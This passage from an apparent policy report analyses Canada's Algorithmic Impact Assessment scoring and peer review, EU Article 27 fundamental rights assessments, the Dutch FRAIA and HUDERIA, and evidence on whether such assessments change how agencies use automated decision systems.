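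*The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a paper written while officials were still designing the tool, predicted that impact assessments would improve decisions and public confidence. They would also provide evidence of due diligence, which could limit an organisation's liability. This gives departments their own reasons to complete an assessment, but they are not always candid in a document they may later use in their defence.

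The government amended the directive in 2021, in 2023 and on 24 June 2025. The 2025 amendments aimed to make systems more transparent, hold senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring. The officials in charge describe the AIA as a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024).

### How the risk points add up

The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees spending and administration across government, issues the directive, and its Secretariat maintains the questionnaire, called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The October 2025 version has 65 questions that measure risk and 41 that measure mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to reduce the risk. The previous version had 51 and 34.

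| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Public scrutiny, exposure to fraud, need for new legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who is accountable, whether a manual alternative exists |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Trade secrecy, use of protected characteristics such as race |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The field, such as social assistance or immigration |
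| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, bias, number of sources |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whether the department consulted the people affected |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 65 | Data quality, audit trail, appeals, privacy |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **75** | |

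The impact level depends on the score as a percentage of 169. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26% to 50%, Level III (high) covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers 76% and above.

Data carries slightly more weight than impact. A system that received all 52 impact points and none anywhere else would score 30.8% and be rated Level II, however badly a wrong decision could hurt someone. No real system would score zero in every other area, since almost any benefits decision uses personal information. But the weighting means that a short formula running on one internal database tends to score lower than a neural network that uses data from five sources, even when both can stop the same payment. This could matter because simple systems can also do serious harm, as Robodebt did with a central calculation that fitted in a spreadsheet.

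The score also depends on the department's opinion of its own project. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the questions, including whether the project needs new policy or legal authority. The Australian department that assured the Cabinet Robodebt needed no new legislation would presumably have answered "no". Officials also choose between "little to no impact" and "very high impact" on people's rights, and can explain their choice in a box.

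### What each level requires

The table below follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the November 2024 proposal that preceded the June 2025 amendments. The adopted directive numbers some clauses differently and may also word them differently. An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of a programme, and the deputy head runs the whole department.

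| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as Level I | Notice must also direct people to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation when the department refuses a benefit or service or takes regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
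| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Training | How to use and explain the system, in general terms | Same as Level I | Also its technical aspects, repeated regularly | Same as Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

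From Level II upwards, the department must also study how the system may affect different groups, for example by gender, age, disability or race.

The individual explanation is fairly demanding because the department must tell the person which main factors led to the output, such as the weights in a score, and how officers used that output. A Dutch parent given this explanation in 2014 would at least have had something specific to dispute.

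Other duties apply at every level. The department must consult its lawyers at the concept stage, test the data and the model for bias, and monitor results once the system is running. The 2024 proposal added a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and the occasions when staff override the system, and to use those records to correct problems. If a supplier owns the software, the government must keep the right to access and test it for an audit or court case, and to let outsiders do so.

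The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood after the 2023 amendments, required less for systems at the lowest levels. Level I systems needed no notice, training or formal approval, and Level II systems needed no formal approval. The proposal added these requirements but also removed the duty to release government-owned source code. That duty had already excluded code that processed highly sensitive data. A researcher or a lawyer might have read the released code, though few claimants would have.

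### One point at the 80% threshold

If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. Below 80%, the score does not change.

Suppose software that assesses housing benefit claims has a risk score of 90. That is 53.3% of 169, so the system is at Level III. With 59 mitigation points it stays there. With 60, exactly 80% of 75, the score falls by 13.5 points to 76.5, or 45.3%, and the system moves to Level II. (The turning point shifts whenever the Secretariat changes the maximum. If it were 77, the department would need 62 points.)

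That one point could matter a great deal to people who claim housing benefit. The department no longer needs a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system, and staff need less training. The requirements for peer review and individual explanations stay the same.

The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, and only from certain scores:

| Level without the deduction | Risk scores that drop a level | Level with the deduction |
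|---|---|---|
| II | 44 to 49 | I |
| III | 87 to 99 | II |
| IV | 129 to 149 | III |

Because the deduction is a percentage, it takes the most points off the scores of the riskiest systems. It can lower about half of the possible Level IV scores to Level III, while roughly a third of Level III scores and a seventh of Level II scores can drop a level. A department whose system drops out of Level IV no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval or a second expert reviewer.

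The deduction can reasonably be defended because it rewards departments for planning safeguards early, and the 15% limit prevents them from making a very risky system look harmless on paper. But departments get the full deduction at 60 points and none below that. A team at 57 therefore has an incentive to look for three easy points, perhaps by putting a data-quality procedure online. Once a team reaches 60, further safeguards don't increase its deduction.

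A sliding deduction would reward every safeguard, but it could also be more lenient. If the 15% grew in proportion to the mitigation score, the housing system would reach Level II with only 31 points. It would be better to base the requirements for human involvement and approval on the risk score before any deduction, because an official can sometimes stop a wrong decision before it takes effect, while good logs help someone correct it afterwards.

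Green's research on human oversight weakens this argument somewhat, since a hurried official who accepts every output may protect nobody. A well-documented system with a fast appeal process could serve claimants better. Whether it would depends on how particular officials work with particular software, and 60 points on a questionnaire don't measure that.

### What happens when the department does not know

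The Secretariat instructs departments to answer every question and, if they don't know an answer, to "select the lowest score option for the question".

Using the lowest-scoring answer when a department is unsure is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that doesn't know whether its audit trail records overrides gets no credit. For risk questions, however, the lowest-scoring answer describes the least risk, so the system looks safer when the department doesn't know the answer.

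If the housing system's team cannot answer two risk questions that would each have added three points, the system scores 84 instead of 90. That is 49.7%, which puts it at Level II without any mitigation points.

This could easily happen with bought software. One question is whether the algorithm uses protected characteristics. If the supplier refuses to tell the department, the department would follow the instruction by giving the lower-scoring answer, presumably "no". A department with a more open supplier could get a higher score for the same model.

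The 2025 questionnaire partly deals with this. Departments can answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data are representative or biased, but must then explain why. Many other risk questions offer only "yes" and "no", or a scale from little impact to very high impact.

The instruction makes some sense at the design stage, when a team may not have chosen a model yet and so can't know how it will behave. But the department has to complete the questionnaire again before launch, and if it still doesn't know whether its software uses race or disability, it has a serious problem. Giving unknown answers the highest score until the department finds evidence would encourage both the department and its supplier to find out.

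### How many points accountability is worth

The questionnaire covers most of the records and safeguards an investigator would need. Some of these questions add to the risk score and others to the mitigation score.

The Secretariat's page gives maximum points only for whole areas. The weight of each answer is in the tool's open source code. The Government of Canada explains to developers that an answer named "item1-3", for example, is worth three points. The estimates below assume that every question carries the average weight for its area, so the real weights may be higher or lower.

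| Subject | What the department must answer | Questions | Counts towards | Estimated points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Has it assigned accountability for designing, developing and maintaining the system? | 1 | Risk | 2 |
| Explainability | Is the algorithm a trade secret, or hard to interpret? | 2 | Risk | 3 |
| Audit trail | Can someone trace the legal authority, each output, the system version, overrides, changes and the authorised decision-maker? | 9 | Mitigation | 16 |
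| Reasons | Can the system give reasons, and do the records help to explain a decision? | 2 | Mitigation | 4 |
| Recourse | Can people challenge the decision? | 1 | Mitigation | 2 |

On this estimate, audit trail, reasons and recourse together make up about 21 of the 75 mitigation points, so a department with none of them could not reach 60. In that sense, the scoring gives accountability significant weight. The audit-trail questions would have covered much of what Mara's tribunal needed, including the model version and the name of the decision-maker, but none of the questions covers how long the department keeps the records.

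Explainability counts for much less. The whole algorithm area is worth 15 of the 169 risk points, so a model that nobody can interpret adds only a few points.

Adding everything into one sum also lets a department make up for one missing safeguard with others. It can lose 15 mitigation points and still get the deduction. For example, it could lose 10 points for consulting nobody and perhaps two more for having no recourse process, and still score above 60 with strong answers on privacy and data quality.

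Apart from the score, the directive requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision. The 2024 proposal would also require the process for doing so to be timely, effective and easy to access. The directive does not require departments to consult the people affected, although AI Now had considered this essential. A department that did not consult the clients its system affects most must explain why in the questionnaire, but the project can go ahead.

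The wording of the mitigation questions changes as a project advances. At the design stage, a department reports whether the audit trail *will* record overrides, and before launch it reports whether there *is* a process for logging them. An early score therefore partly reflects measures that the department has promised but may not yet have put in place.

### How peer review checks the answers

Departments score themselves, so it matters whether anyone checks their answers. In 2022, stakeholders wanted the government to develop a framework for peer review, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The government published such a framework in January 2025.

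Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department chooses one or more experts, who may come from another public body, a university, a campaign group, a trade union or a company. Each should normally have at least five years' relevant experience. The department gives them the completed AIA, the results of bias tests, details of the data and, where possible, access to the model. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.

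Reviewers first compare the questionnaire answers with the evidence and confirm the impact level, because a wrong level would mean the department was following the wrong requirements. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. They then examine issues such as fairness, privacy, security and whether the model suits its purpose. Levels II and III require a single report, and Level IV requires at least two independent reports.

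The report separates minor issues from major ones, which often require substantial changes before launch. The department writes a response, and the assistant deputy minister considers both documents before the system goes live. The department may reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The guide encourages departments to publish the response but doesn't require it, so the public may see the criticism without learning what the department did about it.

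A peer reviewer can question the department and judge its work, which are two parts of Bovens's definition of accountability. However, the reviewer cannot impose consequences, and the department picks and often pays the reviewer. The guide lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest, recommends experts from outside the department, and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. Publication provides some further protection, because an expert who approves an obviously flawed system does so under their own name. But the department can replace the full report with a plain-language summary if it cites security, privacy or intellectual property.

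The biggest gap is at Level I, which requires no peer review. A department that understates a system's risks enough to reach Level I also avoids the expert who would have checked the score. The American rules have a similar weakness. In Canada, a Level I score is still subject to checks by the department's own privacy officials, who should see the AIA before publication, and by the Secretariat, which oversees compliance. Adding peer review for a random sample of Level I systems would cost little.

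### When departments complete, update and publish an assessment

A department completes the AIA at the beginning of the design phase, when the result can still influence what it builds, and again shortly before the system enters use, to make sure the answers describe the finished product. An earlier version had about 80 questions, and its start page, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, estimated that the form took at least 35 minutes. Gathering the evidence properly takes much longer, and the Secretariat recommends a team with expertise in business processes, data, system design and the people the service is for.

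After launch, the department must review the assessment on a schedule it sets, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Level III and IV systems and for those that affect many people. Only a new assessment with updated information can lower a system's level; putting the required safeguards into practice does not.

The department publishes the final result on the government's open data portal, in English and French, before the system enters use. Readers can see the score and the written answers, which vary in usefulness. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model in the employment insurance programme, the department explains how it would keep the system to its stated purpose. It cites its obligation to follow the directive, which applies to every system the directive covers.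 It also says that staff manually check a random selection of claims for which no change in benefit is expected, a practice an auditor could verify.

Publishing the assessment before a system starts deciding cases gives journalists and claimants' groups a chance to object first. But the directive sets no minimum interval between publication and launch, so a department could launch a system the day after publishing.

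### What happens if a department does not comply

Under the 2023 directive, the Treasury Board could respond to non-compliance with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allowed and the Board considered appropriate. The directive referred to a separate framework for consequences for institutions and individuals. It set no fixed penalty and provided no compensation to people harmed by a system that a department had failed to assess.

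The November 2024 proposal removed that section. Removing it would not by itself take away the Treasury Board's powers, which come from the act, but readers would no longer learn about them from the directive. The proposal put more emphasis on supervision. Before launch, the responsible senior official would have to approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective, transparent and compliant, and send it to the Secretariat. The Secretariat would monitor how departments apply the directive, recommend improvements and publish an annual summary of their reports.

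A signed summary gives an investigator a named official to question, which the Royal Commission on Robodebt would probably have found useful, but the summary is still the department's account of its own system. The Treasury Board has the most direct control at Level IV, where it can refuse approval. At the other levels a department approves its own systems, and the Secretariat has to notice a problem and persuade the department, or the ministers on the Treasury Board, to act.

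Because the directive is a government policy rather than an act of Parliament, the Treasury Board can strengthen it every few years as technology changes, but it can also drop requirements without a parliamentary vote, as it did with the source-code duty. Writing the assessment duty into a statute such as the Privacy Act, which already governs how departments handle personal information, would make it harder to weaken. Such a law would have to cover more than privacy, because a department can handle everyone's data lawfully and still calculate their benefits wrongly.

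## Impact assessments built on fundamental rights

Canada's questionnaire adds its answers together, so a department can offset one missing safeguard with others. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) starts from legal rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Assessors identify the rights a system would interfere with and, in fuller versions, decide whether the interference is justified.

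European courts regularly decide the same question. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. A government may limit most others if a law permits it and the measure passes four tests:

- **Legitimate aim:** the government is pursuing a purpose that justifies limiting the right.
- **Suitability:** the measure helps to achieve that purpose.
- **Necessity:** no less harmful measure would work about as well.
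- **Proportionality:** the benefit outweighs the harm to the people affected.

Failing one test is enough to rule out the measure. A fraud model that finds no more fraud than random checks fails on suitability, no matter how good its audit trail is.

### What Article 27 of the AI Act requires

Many public bodies in the EU will have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from 2 December 2027, when the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin. *Article 27* of the AI Act applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for example in education, healthcare, social services, housing and justice (*Recital 96*). Both must assess every listed high-risk use except those in critical infrastructure, such as water supply. Banks and insurers must also assess AI that scores people's credit or prices their life and health insurance.

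Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information
- how human oversight will work
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

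None of these six elements expressly requires the deployer to justify the interference. An agency could describe a harmful fraud model accurately, add a sensible complaints procedure and cover every point. A regulator might interpret the general duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights as requiring such a justification, and a court could still apply the four tests later.

In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. Fifty towns using the same product could then avoid repeating the same analysis, but one town might use the product's scores to order a check of records and another to stop payments. If the deployer considers that any of the six elements has changed, it must update the information.

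The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, except for some systems that the authority has allowed into use early for exceptional reasons. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to wait for approval.

The FRIA overlaps with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. The FRIA originally had to complement the DPIA, but under the July 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, a deployer may instead refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. ECNL, a European organisation that works on civil society law, had recommended cross-references. According to its *AI Omnibus* (2026), some industry groups had wanted to abolish FRIAs, and there was a risk during the negotiations that DPIAs would in effect replace them.

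The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns that cross-references to data protection impact assessments could become a shortcut that narrows fundamental rights impact assessments to data protection. A data protection impact assessment for a fraud model might thoroughly cover who can read claimants' bank statements but barely address the harm to a family that can't pay its rent during an investigation. An agency that mostly linked to that assessment would then miss the more serious harm.

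The AI Office, part of the European Commission, must develop an official template for the FRIA. In an annex to a 2026 letter to parliament, *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations said the template was still in development and expected in mid-2026. The July amendments repeated the instruction to develop it but set no deadline. Agencies that want to start earlier can use the Dutch assessment or a five-phase model that ECNL developed with the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

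Article 27 doesn't require anyone to publish the full assessment. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities enter a summary of the findings in the EU database when they register their use of a high-risk system, but part of that database is not public. Even a published FRIA could be hard to follow if it refers to a DPIA, because agencies don't normally publish their DPIAs.

### The Dutch assessment

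The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) goes further than Article 27 because the team must argue whether an interference with rights is acceptable. Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry in 2021. According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), the second version, released in February 2026, is simpler and marks the questions that correspond to Article 27.

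The assessment is also suitable for software that isn't AI but has direct legal effects or influences how the government categorises people, as Robodebt's income averaging did.

*Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a team of four to seven people, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, discuss the questions in the same room. The separate guidance, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), adds that at least two people should understand the technology well enough to question it, so that the team doesn't depend on one expert. The chair should have no stake in the project.

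The team works through five parts.

1. **Why?** The team defines the problem and the goal, identifies the legal basis, names the person with final responsibility and plans how to stop using the system. If the AI Act bans the system, the project ends here.
2. **What?** It examines the data and possible bias, decides how accurate the system has to be, and works out what its errors would lead to.
3. **How?** It describes what officials will do with the output, whether they can depart from it, and how people affected can report problems. A team assessing the Dutch childcare model should have discovered here that a high score stopped payments.
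4. **Human rights.** It lists the rights the system could affect and keeps those it would realistically affect. A lawyer then checks specific legislation, such as equal treatment law, and relevant court rulings.
5. **Conclusion.** It weighs the interests for and against the system and writes advice. A senior official or politician makes the decision and accepts any remaining risks.

The team applies the general tests in part 4 only if legislation and case law haven't settled the matter. It first grades the interference as light, medium or serious, depending on how close the threatened right is to basic values such as autonomy and dignity, and how far people could still exercise it. A serious interference is justified only if the system is very effective and there is no real alternative. A small improvement may be enough to justify a light one.

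The team then decides whether using the system would be reasonable given its effectiveness, and whether it would be reasonable given the alternatives. If either answer is no, the instructions are to stop and start over. Gerards and colleagues acknowledge that the final weighing can never be completely rational, because there is no objective way to compare, say, cost savings with privacy.

The method is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. An agency usually can't find out what data the supplier trained the model on, and a tool that can be used for almost any task has no single goal to test. Gerards and colleagues advise teams to assess specific uses, such as summarising objection letters, and to consider how to prevent other uses.

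The Dutch assessment isn't compulsory in itself. In a late 2025 letter to parliament, published on the government's Officiële Bekendmakingen site, the interior ministry said it recommended the assessment and encouraged agencies to publish the results in the Algorithm Register. It was also exploring a more binding duty for certain types of algorithms. Under the guidance, agencies that publish an assessment should replace references to internal documents with the relevant text, which would also solve the problem with DPIA cross-references.

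### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe wrote its HUDERIA method for governments and companies in many countries, and it leaves them more freedom than the Dutch assessment does. It is voluntary even for countries that join the Council's AI convention. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains four elements, which users may reorder or adopt in part.

The first element is an analysis of the context. The team describes the system and looks for risk factors in its field of use, its design and the way the organisation will run it. It then identifies possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A set of "zero questions" helps the team decide whether to build or use the system at all. These include whether an existing process would solve the problem better and whether the organisation has enough staff and money to manage the risks. The team can abandon the project at this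 point, or skip the remaining elements if the risks are insignificant.

The second element, stakeholder engagement, is optional. The team identifies the people most at risk and those with the least influence over the system. Its members also consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. Officials with steady salaries, for instance, may underestimate how a two-week gap in benefits affects a household. The team then sets goals for the consultation, chooses a method and carries it out. The Council of Europe's April 2026 edition does not yet include the detailed question lists for this element.

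In the third element, the team rates each possible harm on four variables.

| Variable | What the team estimates | Example for a welfare fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is | A family loses the income it needs for rent |
| Scope | How many people it affects, and for how long | Hundreds of wrongly investigated claimants a month, many from one group |
| Reversibility | How fully, and with how much effort, people can recover | Back payments restore the money but not a lost home |
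| Probability | How likely the harm is | How often flags are wrong and lead to suspended payments |

HUDERIA doesn't prescribe how to combine the ratings. Teams may use numbers, a matrix or written rules, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a team rates scale and scope from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Evicting a few families (5 × 1) would then score the same as sending thousands of people a letter a day late (1 × 5). The Council of Europe suggests taking account of both severe harm to a few people and minor harm to many. A team could do this by requiring a full review of any harm rated 5 for scale, however few people it affects.

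The last element is a mitigation plan, which puts avoiding harm first, then reducing it, then restoring people to their earlier position and, as a last resort, compensating them. For a fraud model, an agency could avoid some harm by removing a discriminatory input and reduce other harm by continuing payments during investigations. If it wrongly stopped someone's benefit, it would pay the arrears, and it might also compensate a family that had lost its home. Once the plan is ready, the team can return to the zero questions. The team also repeats the review when the system or its surroundings change.

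### A welfare fraud model under the four tests

The fraud tool used earlier to compare the Canadian, EU and US rules can show how the tests work. All the figures here are invented. An agency receives 40,000 benefit claims a month and investigates the 1,000 that a model ranks highest. One claimant in five was born abroad. The model uses how long people have lived in the country and how often they have moved, but not their country of birth. The agency has tested a simpler model without those two inputs.

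| How the agency picks 1,000 claims | Fraud cases found | Innocent foreign-born claimants investigated | Innocent native-born claimants investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 196 (2.5% of the group) | 784 (2.5%) |
| Full model | 60 | 480 (6.0%) | 460 (1.4%) |
| Simpler model | 54 | 239 (3.0%) | 707 (2.2%) |

The full model triples the number of fraud cases found and reduces the number of innocent people investigated from 980 to 940. But an innocent claimant born abroad is about four times as likely to be investigated as one born in the country.

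An agency can produce figures like these without holding sensitive data itself. In 2025 the Dutch economic policy bureau CPB developed a "selectivity scan" with the national statistics office and UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefits. The scan links UWV's selections to the statistics office's data on characteristics such as migration background, which UWV never sees. According to the annex by the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, the scan can also reveal unequal treatment when people make the selection.

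The assessor first checks whether a law allows the agency to use these data to select claims. If none does, the project stops. Otherwise, the assessor applies the four tests.

Finding benefit fraud is a legitimate aim, but "cutting benefit spending by 5%" would be a poor way to define it, because every wrongly refused claim would count as progress. The agency should adopt a goal it can measure properly, such as raising the share of investigations that find fraud.

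**Suitability.** Finding 60 cases instead of 20 is a clear improvement, but the comparison has to use random checks. If investigators used to concentrate on newcomers, a model tested only on their old cases could look accurate because it repeated their choices. If the model had found only 22 cases, the assessor could reject it at this step, since two more cases a month would hardly justify a serious interference with anyone's rights.

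**Necessity.** The simpler model finds 90% as much fraud as the full one. The full model finds six more cases a month, but it also leads the agency to investigate 241 more innocent people born abroad. The assessor should probably reject the full model, and equal treatment law might rule it out even before this test. The agency must also consider alternatives without a model, such as comparing every claimant's declared wages with tax records before the first payment. If that would prevent most of the fraud, the agency wouldn't need either model.

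**Proportionality.** Suppose checking wages would miss most of the fraud, so the simpler model passes the necessity test. Each month it leads to 54 justified investigations and 946 unjustified ones. If investigators only compare records the agency already holds, most innocent claimants will hardly notice, and the agency can reasonably defend the model. If the agency suspends payments for six weeks during each investigation, 946 innocent households a month lose money they need for food and rent. The assessor should conclude that the agency may use the model only if it does not suspend payments during investigations.

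Careful assessors could disagree about a case between these two, such as one where investigators demanded bank statements and visited people's homes but payments continued.

### Rights reasoning compared with a points score

The main advantage of a points system is consistency. Two Canadian departments that give the same answers get the same impact level, whereas two Dutch teams could call the same home visits a "medium" or a "serious" interference. But consistent scoring can miss important differences. Both fraud models could get the same answer to Canada's question about protected characteristics, because neither uses country of birth directly, but comparing them under the necessity test shows how they differ.

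A rights assessment takes more staff time than Canada's form. Gerards and colleagues suggest about five hours of meetings. For four to seven people, that comes to 20 to 35 working hours, not counting the lawyer's research and the collection of evidence. Canada's form is much quicker to fill in, though departments also need time to gather the evidence for it.

The Dutch method also requires a lawyer who can research fundamental rights, and a small municipality may not employ one. Officials can complete most of a questionnaire without legal training, although Canada also involves outside experts at its more demanding levels.

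The main evidence on how the Dutch assessment works in practice comes from pilots at 15 public bodies, which the interior ministry commissioned in 2023. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis et al., 2024) reports the results. According to Digital Government's *FRAIA Useful Tool for Human Rights Conversation* (2024), many participants had been sceptical but came away with a good impression and valued the mix of legal, ethical and technical views. A summary on Privacy-Web adds that some found the process time-consuming and some questions less relevant.

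Utrecht University's *New publication on Responsible AI by Data School* (2025) presents a journal article by Muis, Straatman and Bart Kamphorst with lessons from 15 assessments. These are apparently the same ones, so the article doesn't enlarge the sample. The university had developed the tool and helped to run the pilots, and Muis and Straatman also worked on the tool's second version. They therefore know the process in detail but are not fully independent judges of it. Because each pilot took place at a different organisation, the results can't show whether separate teams would agree about the same system.

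HUDERIA is newer. The Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* announced a meeting of 20 to 25 technical experts to comment on how practical HUDERIA is. Their comments could improve the method, but the meeting is not a trial of it.

Reasoning from rights leaves more room for judgement than a points score does. A team can consider something no questionnaire anticipated, such as stallholders losing a day's income because investigators always visit on market day. But a team that wants its project to go ahead can also more easily call a serious interference "medium" and dismiss the alternatives in a sentence. An independent chair can challenge that, but the project leader is still on the team. A team can skew a points score too, though an outsider can more easily find the answer that changed the result.

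A team that reasons from rights can conclude that an agency should not use a system under any conditions. Canada's scoring method doesn't allow that conclusion, because even the highest score only triggers more safeguards and a higher level of approval. At that level, however, the Treasury Board can refuse permission, whereas a Dutch team only gives advice, and the official it advises may be the one who wanted the system. Under Article 27, the agency reports the results to the regulator but doesn't need its approval.

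Governments could use a quick score to pick out the risky projects, then the four tests to decide whether each should go ahead. Someone outside the agency would need the power to refuse a project, and would have to see the figures for both the simpler model and the one the agency prefers.

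## Whether impact assessments change what agencies do

Impact assessments take staff time, and Canada has required them for long enough to examine what they achieve. If they work, some departments should have changed, delayed or dropped a system because of an assessment, or outsiders should have learned enough from one to challenge a system.

### How many assessments Canada has published

Departments were slow to publish assessments under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a Globe and Mail report from the directive's early days that only one assessment existed, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. By the directive's third review, around 2022, there were five. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, noted that the directive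 covered only systems developed or bought since April 2020 and that the pandemic had taken up departments' resources. They also thought many departments might not know about the directive or which systems it covered. Another federal agency had counted more than 300 AI projects across the government in 2019–20, though many were probably out of scope.

Departments published some of the first assessments only after the systems were in use. The Canadian government began requiring publication before launch in 2023, according to its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. At the time of the third review, the Treasury Board Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the directive, although the possible consequences ranged from training to financial penalties.

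Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows a later one from the border agency, released in November 2024. The government added another, on facial recognition for passports, in August 2025.

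Kaye did not break the 22 down by impact level. A visa triage system at IRCC is at Level II. According to results published by the Government of Canada, a model that sorts old employment insurance claims scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, so the directive required no peer review and no notice to clients. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about their file, but a client who doesn't know that software sorted their claim has little reason to ask.

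These totals can't show how many assessments are missing. The federal register that Das and colleagues examined lists 409 AI systems, but many are still in development or aren't used in decisions about people. The Government of Canada also compiled the register partly from published assessments, so a system that a department failed to assess may be missing from the register too.

None of these sources names a Canadian project that a department stopped or redesigned because of its assessment. This is limited evidence against assessments, because departments have to publish only the final version of an assessment, before the system enters use. A project dropped at the design stage might leave no public trace.

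### San José's camera pilot

San José, California, changed a project while an assessment was under way. In July 2023 the city council told staff to test whether software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. Staff mounted cameras on a city vehicle that drove around one district, and companies used the images to train software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people might be living in.

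Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe the assessment their research group carried out with the city's privacy office. Many residents feared the city would use the system to punish homeless people rather than help them find housing. Then the Guardian put the pilot on its front page, and a campaign group called it dystopian. The city stopped trying to detect tents and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety, which residents had raised as a priority during the assessment.

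Young and Kneese credit the Guardian with getting the city to act, but the assessment seems to have influenced what the city did instead. City staff told them that publishing the assessment earlier could have answered some of the newspaper's criticisms. This is a single case, described by people who worked on the assessment. The city had also planned to consider residents' comments before using the technology more widely, so it might have made the same change later without the article.

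### Canada's visa triage system

IRCC uses its triage system for temporary resident visas, which tourists and visiting relatives apply for from abroad. The system is separate from Chinook, the visa-processing tool that researchers could not find in the federal register. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared IRCC's assessment and a National Research Council peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

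IRCC describes the process as follows:

1. The software sorts applications into tiers according to their complexity.
2. It finds some applicants eligible automatically, but it cannot refuse anyone.
3. An officer checks whether each of these applicants is admissible to Canada, and can reconsider their eligibility if new information comes up.
4. Officers decide the remaining applications, including every refusal.

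Officers don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis of an application. This protects them from automation bias, because the software gives them no advice to follow, but it also makes a bad rule harder for them to notice. Dutch officials had the same difficulty with the childcare model's scores.

The system's overall rating is Level II, or moderate impact. IRCC chose "little to no impact" for people's rights and freedoms, on the grounds that the software only sorts applications, automates only positive findings and follows immigration law. IRCC reports that it tests for bias, keeps an audit trail and logs overrides, but repeatedly notes that the documents are not public. It gives little detail about which facts determine an application's tier or how the tier affects what happens next. The form requires little more, since only nine of its 65 risk questions call for a long written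 answer.

The peer reviewers supplied some of the missing technical detail. The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests that an expert can follow. The reviewers praised its transparency and documentation but suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain, so the review put a reason for the design on record but did not change the type of model.

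To study applicants' experience, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, the oldest from June 2021. Software grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers closely read the three groups specifically about temporary visas, which made up about 5% of the collection, or roughly 160 posts. They found three differences, which they call asymmetries, between the official account and applicants' experience.

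| Asymmetry | Official account | Applicants' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (who knows how decisions are made) | The model is easy to interpret and well documented | People guess how much money or property is enough |
| Jurisdictional (where people apply from) | The same rules apply to everyone, and the bias analysis mentions gender | People ask whether their nationality or a US visa makes a difference |
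| Temporal-relational (what waiting does to people's lives) | Effects are moderate and reversible | Delays and refusals disrupt jobs, weddings and family visits |

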